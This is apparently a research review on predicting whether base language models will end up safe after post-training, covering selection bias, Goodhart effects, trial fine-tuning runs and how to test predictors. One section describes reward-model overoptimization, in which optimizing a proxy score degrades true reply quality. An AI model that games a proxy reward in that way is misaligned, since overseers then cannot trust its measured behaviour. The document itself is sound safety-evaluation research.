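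To forecast safety, separation would have to be measured on base models, where it is much smaller than after post-training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.69 as a base model and 5.67 as a chat model, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.48 and 8.37. Llama-3.2-3B therefore had the lower score before post-training but the higher score afterward, and it also ended safer, with a compliance rate of 30% against 57%. Two models are too few to show that the score ranks base models wrongly, especially since the 95% intervals for their base scores overlap (0.76 to 2.70 and 0.52 to 1.63). Messenger computed these intervals by resampling the 16 pairs, and both base scores fall just outside their own intervals, which is another sign that the measurement is unstable.

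A developer would therefore need many more than 16 pairs to tell base models apart. The prompts would have to work without a chat format, and the score would have to be comparable across architectures. One option is to train a simple classifier on activations from some of the prompts and use its accuracy on the others as the score, as long as the prompts are hard enough that some models fail. The developer would then have to test whether this score predicts safety after post-training better than model size or base-model behaviour does.

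## What goes wrong when a model is chosen by its score?

A correlation measures how well a score orders a whole pool of models, but a developer who post-trains only the top scorer relies on the score for one model, which isn't typical of the pool. That model probably came first partly because it is good and partly because the score overestimated it. This overestimate tends to be larger when the pool is larger.

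### What to expect from the top scorer

Suppose scores and outcomes are jointly normal with correlation r, and scale both to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each model's outcome is then

outcome = r × score + √(1 − r²) × W

where W is a standard normal variable independent of the score. Picking the highest score tells the developer nothing about W, which still averages zero for the chosen model. Its expected outcome is therefore

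E[outcome of the top scorer] = r × m_N

where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. There is no simple formula for m_N, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values. The table multiplies them by four correlations.

| Candidates | Expected top score | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
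| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.76 | 2.26 |

With r = 0.5 and ten candidates, the chosen model should end up 0.77 standard deviations above average, but a developer who took the score at face value would expect 1.54. With 100 candidates, the model should end up 1.25 above average, and the developer would expect 2.51. Using the score is still much better than choosing at random, which gives zero on average, and a larger pool improves the result. But the gap between the result the developer expects and the
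 one they should get, (1 − r)m_N, also grows, from 0.77 to 1.25.

The same expression gives the expected regret, because the best model in the pool has an expected outcome of m_N. Choosing by a score with correlation r therefore gives, on average, a fraction r of the improvement that perfect knowledge would give, whatever the pool size. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.8, the expected improvement is 1.23, almost as much as with 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.5.

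In a constructed example, models have an average refusal rate of 70% after post-training, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If r = 0.5, taking the top score of ten at face value predicts a refusal rate of 85.4% for that model, but the correct expectation is 77.7%. The chosen model still has about a one in five chance of refusing less often than the average candidate.

A developer with enough compute to post-train two of the ten models can reduce this risk by post-training the top two scorers and keeping the better one. That raises the expected outcome from 0.77 to about 1.14 standard deviations. Doing the same with two randomly chosen models would give 0.56.

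### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If ten options have the same true value and the estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate will be too high by 1.54 standard deviations of the error on average.

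The general proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, takes one line. Let c be the chosen option and b the option that is truly best, and write e for an estimate and v for a true value. Then

e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. Since b is the same option whatever the estimates are, its error averages zero. The disappointment on the left therefore averages at least zero.

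The curse is weaker when the options differ greatly in true value, because the highest estimate then usually belongs to the best option. It is also weaker when the options share the same errors. For example, a judge that is equally lenient to every model gives none of them an advantage.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the decision may be good even though the forecast of its value is too optimistic. A developer who only wants the best of ten models can therefore still pick the top scorer, but one who must judge whether that model will meet a release threshold needs to correct the forecast. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it. In the normal example, this means multiplying the standardized score by r. A regression line fitted to the results of earlier models makes this correction automatically,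 as long as the new candidates resemble the earlier ones.

The correction can also change the ranking if some scores are more reliable than others. In another constructed example, a test estimates each model's future refusal rate without bias. Model A's estimate is 15 points above average, based on 16 prompts, and model B's is 10 points above average, based on 500. If noise makes up 70% of the variance in estimates like A's and 40% in estimates like B's, the developer should keep 30% of A's lead and 60% of B's. That leaves 4.5 points for A and 6 for B, so B is the better choice.

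### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The selection formula describes the regressional effect. The score equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. No choice of score avoids this completely, because every score has some error. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this hardly seems to be what the original law was about. That is a fair point, since the correlation between the score and the goal does not break down, and a higher score still means a better expected outcome.

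The extremal effect appears when a score is so unusual that its earlier relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose a score that favors larger models was tested on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones were safer after a certain post-training recipe. A developer then scores a model with 200 billion parameters, and it ranks first by a wide margin. The recipe may contain too few safety examples to change such a large model much, and the original test included no model large enough to reveal this. This example is hypothetical, but Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger size went from an advantage to a disadvantage when only the training environment changed.

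*Zen-NAS* (2021) describes architecture searches, each aimed at maximizing one zero-cost proxy, for image networks with at most a million parameters. At each of 96,000 steps, a search altered one network in a population of up to 256, scored the new network and dropped the lowest scorer if the population was full. The researchers then trained the highest-scoring network from each search, along with 32 random networks for comparison.

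| Score used in the search | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zen-Score | 96.2 | 80.1 |
| TE-Score | 96.1 | 77.2 |
| NASWOT | 96.0 | 77.5 |
| FLOPs | 93.1 | 64.7 |
| Gradient norm | 92.8 | 65.4 |
| None (average of random networks) | 93.5 | 71.1 |

Every search improved its score, but the searches using FLOPs and gradient norm ended with networks less accurate than the random average. The shortfall was about six points on CIFAR-100, roughly two standard deviations of the random networks' accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it was small enough to be chance. The developers of Zen-Score made this comparison with one trained network per score, and they had an interest in the other scores doing badly. They also searched for low SynFlow scores, although other researchers treat high ones as better, so the SynFlow result (95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 75.9% on CIFAR-100) is weak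 evidence about SynFlow as a proxy.

The FLOPs result is surprising because FLOPs was one of the two best predictors in Krishnakumar and colleagues' comparison, which mostly used random architectures. With the number of parameters capped, a search can raise FLOPs by moving weights into early layers, where the network applies each weight at more positions in the image. After 96,000 steps, the search had probably taken this to an extreme rarely seen in random architectures.

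Even without a long search, a proxy that correlates well with accuracy can also rank a bad network first. In their review of zero-cost proxies, Li and colleagues looked up the accuracy of the network that each proxy ranks first in NAS-Bench-201. On ImageNet16-120, SynFlow's top network reached only 26.08%, although SynFlow's correlation with accuracy there was 0.76 in Krishnakumar and colleagues' data. GraSP's top network reached 5.46%. The best network reached 47.31%, and the one with the most parameters reached 41.44%. The top-scoring network is sometimes close to the best, though. When the networks differed only in the widths of their layers, choosing by parameter count gave one with 70.28% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the best possible was 70.92%.

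The causal effect occurs only when someone intervenes on a trait that correlates with safety but doesn't cause it. Suppose that base models tend to be safer when their pretraining data contains more assistant-style text, meaning dialogues in which an assistant answers questions and declines harmful requests. Suppose also that this is because careful developers both include such text and filter out harmful material. Another developer then adds a million scripted dialogues but skips the filtering. The new model scores higher because it continues harmful prompts with refusals, but it lacks whatever made the earlier models safe.

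Added text can also improve both the score and the outcome. Documents about well-behaved AI did so in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, although the variant with the best base score did much worse after post-training than that score suggested. Capability research provides a clearer example of failure. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the lowest learning rate gave better perplexity than the highest but worse results after fine-tuning, so a developer who lowered the rate to improve perplexity would have made the fine-tuned model worse.

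In the adversarial effect, somebody else has a reason to raise the score. In another hypothetical case, a company that sells base models learns that its customers rank them by a public set of harmful prompts. It could train on those prompts or on paraphrases of them. It could also, without being dishonest, release whichever of its 100 pretraining runs scored highest and not mention the other 99. Customers would then see a score that already contains a lot of lucky error. Private prompts would protect against this better than a more accurate public test.

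### When extreme errors decide the choice

With normal errors, selection gives a smaller gain than the score promises, but the gain keeps growing with the pool. With errors that are occasionally enormous, it can shrink to nothing. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for a score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X an independent error. They asked what happens to the average V of candidates with U above some threshold t as t rises:

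- If X has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average V falls back to that of all candidates.
- If X has a tail thinner than any exponential curve and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit.

When the error in a score is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, an extremely high score usually comes from one enormous error, and the candidate is no better than average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* takes its name from this case, in which strong selection works no better than not selecting at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds an even worse case. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the top scores.

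These results concern the limit, but a constructed example shows the same problem in small pools. Suppose a score correlates at 0.8 with the outcome for most models, but 2% of models trigger a fault in the test that adds a large random amount to their scores. If a pool contains a faulty score, its top scorer is more or less random. The top scorer's expected outcome is 1.01 standard deviations above the mean with ten candidates and 0.27 with 100, compared with 1.23 and 2.01 without the fault. The larger pool gives a worse result because it is more likely to contain a faulty score. A researcher who validated the score on 20 models would have a 67% chance of seeing no faulty scores.

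A refusal rate can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, but a score that divides by an estimated spread, as Messenger's separation does, has no such limit. It can become huge if the estimated spread happens to be near zero, which is most likely with very few prompts. Before trusting an unusually high score, a developer should read some of the model's replies, since a judge may rate a model as perfectly harmless when it returns empty text to every prompt.

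Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how much people would like a reply. The models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are light-tailed too. But the reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of the true value, and the researchers think this is probably false in practice.

### What happened with reward models

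The most detailed measurements of selection by an imperfect score come from reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to avoid the cost of human ratings. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then used these to choose among a language model's replies or to train the language model. As they optimized more strongly for the smaller models' scores, the gold model's score rose and then fell.

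One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, works exactly like choosing a base model by its score. The language model writes n replies, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of chosen replies has moved from the original one:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, the gold reward followed the curve

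R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β selection does more harm than good. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to the regressional effect and most of β to the extremal one. A regressional effect with normal errors can't explain the fall, because in that case the gold reward always rises with the score. Reward models with more parameters had a smaller β.

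*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve for methods in the DPO family, which don't use a separate reward model. Quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies, also fell when training moved the model too far from its starting point.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to the picture. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The achievable gain was roughly proportional to

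√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. This law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the possible gain by only about 41%, and selecting more strongly than the data support risks making the replies worse.

Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to picking the best of many normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to choosing among base models. Their proof also caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. For the best of ten, K is 1.40 and the cap is 1.67, slightly above the gain of 1.54 from a perfect score.

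### Why the leading models are hard to order

A score without extreme errors can still rank the best few models poorly. When Li and colleagues recalculated the correlations for only the most accurate 5% of networks, nearly all the correlations dropped sharply, including those for parameter count. Range restriction explains part of the drop, since in normally distributed data it would reduce a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.44 among the top 5%.

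The top models also get closer together as the pool grows. If outcomes are normally distributed, the best and second-best models are on average 0.54 standard deviations apart in a pool of ten and 0.36 apart in a pool of 100. Refusal rates can be even closer because they can't exceed 100%. If the post-training seed accounts for 19% of the variance, as Chang and colleagues found, then comparing the top two models on one run each would rank them in the wrong order about 22% of the time in a pool of ten and 30% in a pool of 100, assuming the average gap between them.

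A new post-training recipe can also change how the models rank. The selection formula still applies, with the outcome under the old recipe as the score. If the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten models under the old recipe has an expected outcome 1.23 standard deviations above the mean under the new one, down from 1.54. If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with the old outcome and is related to the new outcome only through the old one, its correlation with the new outcome is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The expected outcome for the model with the highest score then falls from 0.77 to 0.62 standard deviations above the mean.

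A developer can therefore treat the few top-scoring models as tied and choose among them by other criteria, such as how often they refuse harmless requests.

### How much pressure does one choice exert?

Much of this evidence comes from far stronger selection than choosing once among ten finished models. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 replies, which gives a KL divergence of about 10, compared with 1.40 for the best of ten. The choice itself also can't produce the causal effect, because the developer changes nothing about the models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes the danger of the extremal effect to optimizing so hard that one leaves the range of typical cases. Ten ordinary models are mostly typical cases, so the main loss should be the regressional one, which the developer can calculate in advance.

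This reply is convincing as long as the ten models are ordinary. It is weaker if one of them is much larger than any model used to test the score, or if their suppliers have already selected for a high score.

The score fails if the developer starts using it to design the pretraining. Suppose a team makes six independent decisions, such as how to filter the data, what data mix to use and what learning rate to set, and each time takes the highest-scoring of ten options. The KL divergences from these six choices add up to 8.4, about the same as from picking the best of 12,000 complete designs. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization, so this is only a rough guide, but the team would clearly be using the score outside the conditions in which it was tested.

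A team that does this can post-train some of its new models after every few decisions and refit the score to the results. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of such updates for reward models trained with RL. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total optimization into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. The updates counteract the extremal effect but leave the regressional one unchanged, so the team would still have to discount the winner's score.

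## Is a trial run a better guide, and how should any predictor be tested?

A static score, which a developer computes without changing the model's weights, can depend only on the model and the data run through it. The outcome also depends on the post-training recipe and the safety test. A trial run reflects both, because the developer applies a small part of the real recipe and then gives the model the real test.

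Trial runs have the biggest advantage when two models look alike but respond differently to training. The two copies that Lu and colleagues trained were nearly equal after SFT, but DPO then separated them. RL also separated them when the researchers rewarded both copies for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the one last trained on web text lost 16.9 points of refusal, compared with 6.1 for the one last trained on safety text.

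A trial that covered only SFT would have missed this difference, so a safety trial needs to include a short piece of every later stage. It has to measure refusal directly, because the two copies' arithmetic rewards rose along nearly the same curve. It also has to run long enough, because the safety copy refused slightly less than the web copy at the start of DPO and began to refuse more only during training. A trial that stopped before that point would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

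### TuneAhead: a forecast from 100 training steps

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) tested trial runs on a much larger scale, though for capability rather than safety. They fine-tuned one chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with LoRA on more than 1,300 combinations of dataset and training settings. They tried to predict each combination's MMLU accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

TuneAhead uses 24 inputs. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and the model's perplexity on it. The other ten come from a trial of 100 training steps. They include how fast the loss falls, how much it fluctuates, how large the gradients are, and how much the loss rises after a small random change to the weights. A tree-based model turns the 24 numbers into a predicted accuracy. The table gives its results for 370 combinations that the researchers kept out of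 its training.

| Predictor | Root-mean-square error (points) | Within 3 points | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating the trial's loss | 7.43 | 32.8% | 0.90 |
| Perplexity on the dataset | 6.58 | 32.8% | 0.92 |
| Dataset inputs only | 3.50 | 49.3% | 0.99 |
| Trial inputs only | 3.38 | 55.6% | 0.99 |
| Slope of the trial's loss | 3.33 | 67.5% | 0.98 |
| Results of smaller models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 | 85.8% | 0.99 |
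| All 24 inputs | 1.47 | 95.1% | 0.99 |

Adding the trial to the dataset inputs cut the error from 3.50 to 1.47 points. It barely improved the ranking, because the dataset inputs alone already gave a correlation of 0.99. In this test, the trial mainly helped forecast the accuracy itself, which a go or no-go decision requires.

The correlations are so high partly because the outcomes vary so much. The errors and the published R² values imply that the actual accuracies have a standard deviation of about 17 points. One run ended at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. If the accuracies of a developer's candidates had a standard deviation of only 2 points and the error stayed at 1.47, R² would fall from 0.99 to 0.46.

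Luo and colleagues also calculated how much compute the forecasts would save, using a success threshold of 55% accuracy that they had fixed in advance. TuneAhead selected 36.1% of the combinations for full fine-tuning, which saved 58.4% of the compute and kept 94.5% of the successful runs. The trials used about 5% as much compute as full runs.

A threshold of 70% gives a less encouraging result. Only 2.9% of the combinations reached it, while TuneAhead approved 8.8%, including 84% of the successes. About 28% of the approved runs therefore succeeded (0.84 × 2.9/8.8). Similarly, if few candidates can meet a strict safety threshold, most of those a predictor approves could easily fail.

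The savings also leave out the compute for the runs TuneAhead learned from. About 940 combinations were not in the test set. At a saving of 0.584 runs per candidate, a developer would have to screen about 1,600 candidates to recover that compute. This counts each combination as one run, although the researchers trained each with three seeds.

The test was probably easier than real use. The datasets were variants of public ones such as Alpaca and Dolly, cut to different sizes, limited to certain subjects or given wrong labels. Because the researchers split the combinations at random, a test dataset could closely resemble one the predictor was trained on. They also had to refit the predictor for each model. With 400 runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct the error was 5.02 points, and with 450 on Qwen2-0.5B it was 3.75.

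TuneAhead's main limitation for predicting alignability is that it compares datasets and settings, not base models. If a developer planned to give ten base models the same post-training, the dataset inputs would be nearly the same for all ten, so TuneAhead would have to rely almost entirely on the trial run to tell the models apart. It is better suited to a different safety problem, predicting which customers' datasets will damage a finished model's refusals.

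### How long should a trial be?

Three of the same researchers worked out a theory of trial length. In their paper on risk decomposition, Luo and colleagues split the expected squared error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

error after a trial of length c = irreducible part + V(c), with V(c) ≈ K c^(−α)

The irreducible part would remain even if the forecaster watched the whole training run. V(c) is the uncertainty that a longer trial removes. K sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks.

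Each training step costs λ, and γ converts that cost into the same units as the error. The best trial length minimizes K c^(−α) + γλc. Setting the derivative to zero gives αK c^(−α−1) = γλ, so

c* = (αK/(γλ))^(1/(α+1))

With K = 100 and γλ = 1, the best trial length for α = 1 is √100 = 10 steps, and the remaining variance V is 100/10 = 10. For α = 0.5, the best length is 50^(2/3), or about 13.6 steps, and V is about 27. When uncertainty shrinks more slowly, the developer should run a longer trial but will still get a worse forecast.

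That pattern does not hold at α = 0.1, where the best length drops to about 8 steps and V is 81, because extra steps reveal too little to justify the compute they use. The paper's formula supports its link between slow decay and long trials over only part of the range.

Luo and colleagues describe three regimes:

- In the static-sufficient regime, facts known before training nearly settle the result, and a trial adds little. Their example is SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative.
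- In the dynamic-critical regime, the result is predictable but only after substantial training. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems on which progress can stall for a long time.
- In the noise-dominant regime, the irreducible part is large, for instance because many labels are wrong, and no trial length helps much.

Nobody has established which regime safety tuning belongs to. Some models differ only after DPO, which suggests the dynamic-critical regime, at least for recipes in which later stages reduce refusals.

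The formula is also hard to apply. Under assumptions about how regular the training is, the theory gives only a lower limit on the uncertainty remaining late in training, but the formula treats that limit as the actual value. To measure how uncertainty shrank, the researchers did 1,500 training runs at each trial length for each task. They intend this calibration to be done once, not repeated for every new model. A cruder method is to lengthen the trial until the forecast stops improving. In TuneAhead, lengthening the trial from 100 to 200 steps raised the share of forecasts within two points only from 82.5% to 82.8%.

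RL makes short trials harder to interpret. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that curves fitted to the first 30% of training steps closely matched the rest of the same runs on maths. But 30% is a long trial, and running it on ten candidates would take as much compute as three full runs. A shorter trial may not be enough. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that performance under RL tends to follow an S-shaped curve, and its final level can't be determined reliably until the curve starts to flatten. Most of their runs ended before that, so they fitted only the local slope.

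A short trial may still rank models correctly even when it can't forecast their final level. Shen and colleagues trained small chess models and found that those with more pretraining performed better at a given amount of RL and improved faster. They saw the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on maths. When an early lead grows like this, even a brief trial would find the better model. But the refusal curves of Lu and colleagues crossed, and when that happens a short trial can pick the wrong model.

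### Using models that someone has already post-trained

A developer can sometimes learn from other people's training runs. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) collected 18 post-trained versions of two models with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The second had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The starting model rarely solved some competition maths problems, and Duan wanted to predict which of these it would solve more often after a new training run.

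Duan held out each version in turn and compared two predictors. One was the best signal from the starting model, such as how often it solved the problem or how probable it found a correct solution. The other was the improvement of a single existing checkpoint from a different family of runs. On the DeepSeek model, the checkpoint's improvement had a correlation of 0.52 with the new run's gains, compared with 0.36 for the best signal. On the Qwen model, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.17.

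Part of that advantage was an artefact. A gain is the pass rate after training minus the pass rate before, and every gain used the same estimate of the earlier rate. If that estimate was too low by chance, the gains of both the checkpoint and the new run looked too large, which made them agree more closely. Duan repeated the comparison with independent samples for the checkpoint and the new run. The checkpoint still did better, by 0.37 to 0.28 on the DeepSeek model and 0.28 to 0.16 on the Qwen model.

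These figures show which problems improve within one base model, but not which of several base models will improve most. The gains on Duan's two models had a correlation of only 0.25, so a finished version of one model is little help in predicting another's gains. The developer would need a finished version of each candidate. Many free base models already have one, because the maker also releases a chat version, and the developer can test its safety without any training.

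Chang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether this would work for safety, based on how often post-trained models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. All the correlations in the table are corrected for sampling noise.

| What the two finished models share | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Base model and safety data | 0.98 |
| Safety data and pretraining corpus | 0.81 |
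| Base model only, with different safety data in SFT | 0.56 |
| Pretraining corpus only, with different safety data in SFT | 0.47 |

An existing checkpoint is an excellent guide to which jailbreaks will work on a new one if both come from the same base model and the same post-training recipe. When the researchers replaced only the safety examples in SFT with other public ones, the correlation fell to 0.56. Results agreed more closely between two different base models trained on the same safety data than between two copies of one base model trained on different safety data. A company's chat version may therefore be a poor guide to what another developer's recipe will produce. These correlations only measure which prompts succeed, though, so a finished model might still predict the overall refusal rate better than it predicts the results of individual prompts.

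### What each plan costs

Suppose a developer has ten candidate models, and that for each one a score takes 1 unit of compute, a trial run takes 10 and full post-training takes 100. The correlations in the table are also assumed. The selection formula puts the expected result at 1.54 times the correlation, measured in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Plan | Cost | Correlation with alignability | Expected result |
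|---|---|---|---|
| Score all ten, post-train the best | 10 + 100 = 110 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Try all ten, post-train the best | 100 + 100 = 200 | 0.8 | 1.23 |
| Post-train all ten, keep the best | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.39 |

Full post-training gets 0.9 instead of 1 because a single run is an imperfect measure of a model's average over seeds. If the seed accounts for 19% of the variance, as Chang and colleagues found, the correlation between one run and the average is √0.81 = 0.9. A developer who releases the winning model itself also keeps any gain from its seed, so the last plan is somewhat more useful in that case.

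If a standard deviation is 10 points of refusal, choosing by trial run instead of by score gains 4.6 points for 90 extra units of compute, slightly less than one full run uses. Post-training all ten gains another 1.5 points for 800 more units. The trial plan is the best of the three unless a point of refusal is worth a great deal.

Combining scores with trial runs can use less compute. A developer could score all ten candidates, run trials on the top three and post-train the best of those, for a total of 140 units. If the errors of the score and the trial are independent, the expected result is about 1.1. Post-training the top two scorers instead uses 210 units and gives at most 1.14.

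All this assumes that the trial's correlation is 0.8, but nobody has measured that correlation for safety across base models. If it were 0.5, the developer would use 200 units to get the result that a score gives with 110. A trial that left out DPO and RL could easily be that weak. The assumed trial is 10% of a full run, twice as long as TuneAhead's, which leaves some room to include part of every stage.

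### A design for testing predictors

Any predictor, whether a score or a trial run, needs the same kind of test. The researcher chooses the base models, records the predictions, and only then post-trains the models. The researcher should also specify in advance the threshold for acting on a prediction and what would count as failure. For example, the method might count as a success if it rejects at least half of the models that turn out unsafe and keeps at least 90% of the safe ones. Chang and colleagues similarly fixed each prediction and how they would interpret the result before running the experiment. They listed separately the comparisons they chose after seeing the data.

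A threshold on the refusal rate also requires a judge whose labels are accurate in absolute terms. In the same study, the WildGuard classifier put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but an audit against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. An error like that may lead to a wrong go or no-go decision even if it barely changes how the models rank.

As with scores for image models, the test needs the parameter-count baseline, several models of each size, unseen model families and at least one new post-training recipe. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how strong the baseline can be. Before any fine-tuning, the scores of nine Qwen and Llama base models on four tasks rose almost steadily with size within each family.

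To check their finding, Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B, a model from another family, where the web copy lost 25.3 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 10.5. The safety copy also lost less than the web copy when they lowered the learning rate in DPO and when they used different preference data.

Training the same recipe with several seeds shows how much of the outcome is luck. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a Turkish model with 151 million parameters, reports helpfulness scores of 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for three seeds of one recipe. The last fourteen checkpoints, across all recipes, ranged only from 75 to 82. The developers now train three seeds in every round and ignore one-point differences.

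But on a small budget, it is better to add models and repeat only a few of them, enough to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that seed-to-seed variation allows. Suppose a predictor's true correlation with alignability is 0.6, the seed accounts for 19% of the variance, and the researcher has the budget for 20 post-training runs. Twenty models with one run each would typically give a correlation of 0.54, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.79. Ten models with two runs each would typically give 0.57, but with a wider interval, from −0.09 to 0.88.

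The test should also cover several safety outcomes. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the safety copy refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, and a classifier's ratings of how harmful the replies were differed at most weakly between the copies. A predictor tested only on refusal rates would score well for picking the safety copy, even though that copy's replies were hardly less harmful.

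Results can also depend on which classifier labels the replies. In Chang and colleagues' data, the pretraining corpus accounted for 51% of the variance in average non-refusal on jailbreaks when WildGuard labelled the replies, before correction for its errors, and 23% when Qwen3Guard did. On harmless prompts, the corpus accounted for 12%, and differences between pretraining runs on the same corpus accounted for 72%. A score that detects differences in training data could therefore predict one of these outcomes well and another poorly.

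Finally, the researcher should post-train some models that the predictor rejects, because its accuracy is hard to estimate from the accepted models alone. If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome across all candidates, its correlation within the top-scoring fifth is only about 0.26, according to the range-restriction formula. A researcher who post-trained only those models might wrongly abandon a useful score. Choosing the rejected models at random keeps the sample representative of all those rejected, and post-training one or two in each round would build up evidence over time.

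### How little eleven models prove

Several of the studies that relate early measurements to later safety compared about eleven models. A correlation from so few models is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval comes from converting r to z = ½ log[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting back. For r = 0.6 and n = 11, z is 0.693 and the margin is also 0.693, so the interval starts at zero.

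| Models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 75 | 0.43 to 0.73 |

With 11 models, a correlation of 0.6 could come from a useless score or from one nearly as good as a full training run. The formula also assumes that the models are independent, so variants of one base model or members of one family give less information than the same number of unrelated models.

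Showing that a score beats a baseline takes far more models than showing that it beats chance. Suppose the score correlates at 0.6 with the outcome, parameter count correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, and the two correlate at 0.5 with each other. A standard test for comparing correlations would need about 240 models for that difference to be significant at the 5% level. Among models of equal size, the score only has to beat chance. About 20 such models would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, and a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85.

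A set of nearly that size already exists. Chang and colleagues used 75 public base models and have released the post-trained versions with a label for each prompt. Anyone could compute a static score on the base models and compare it with the outcomes without post-training anything. The models share one size and architecture, and three were trained on each pretraining corpus, so a good result would still need checking on other families and larger models. A poor result would be a strong reason not to run that check.
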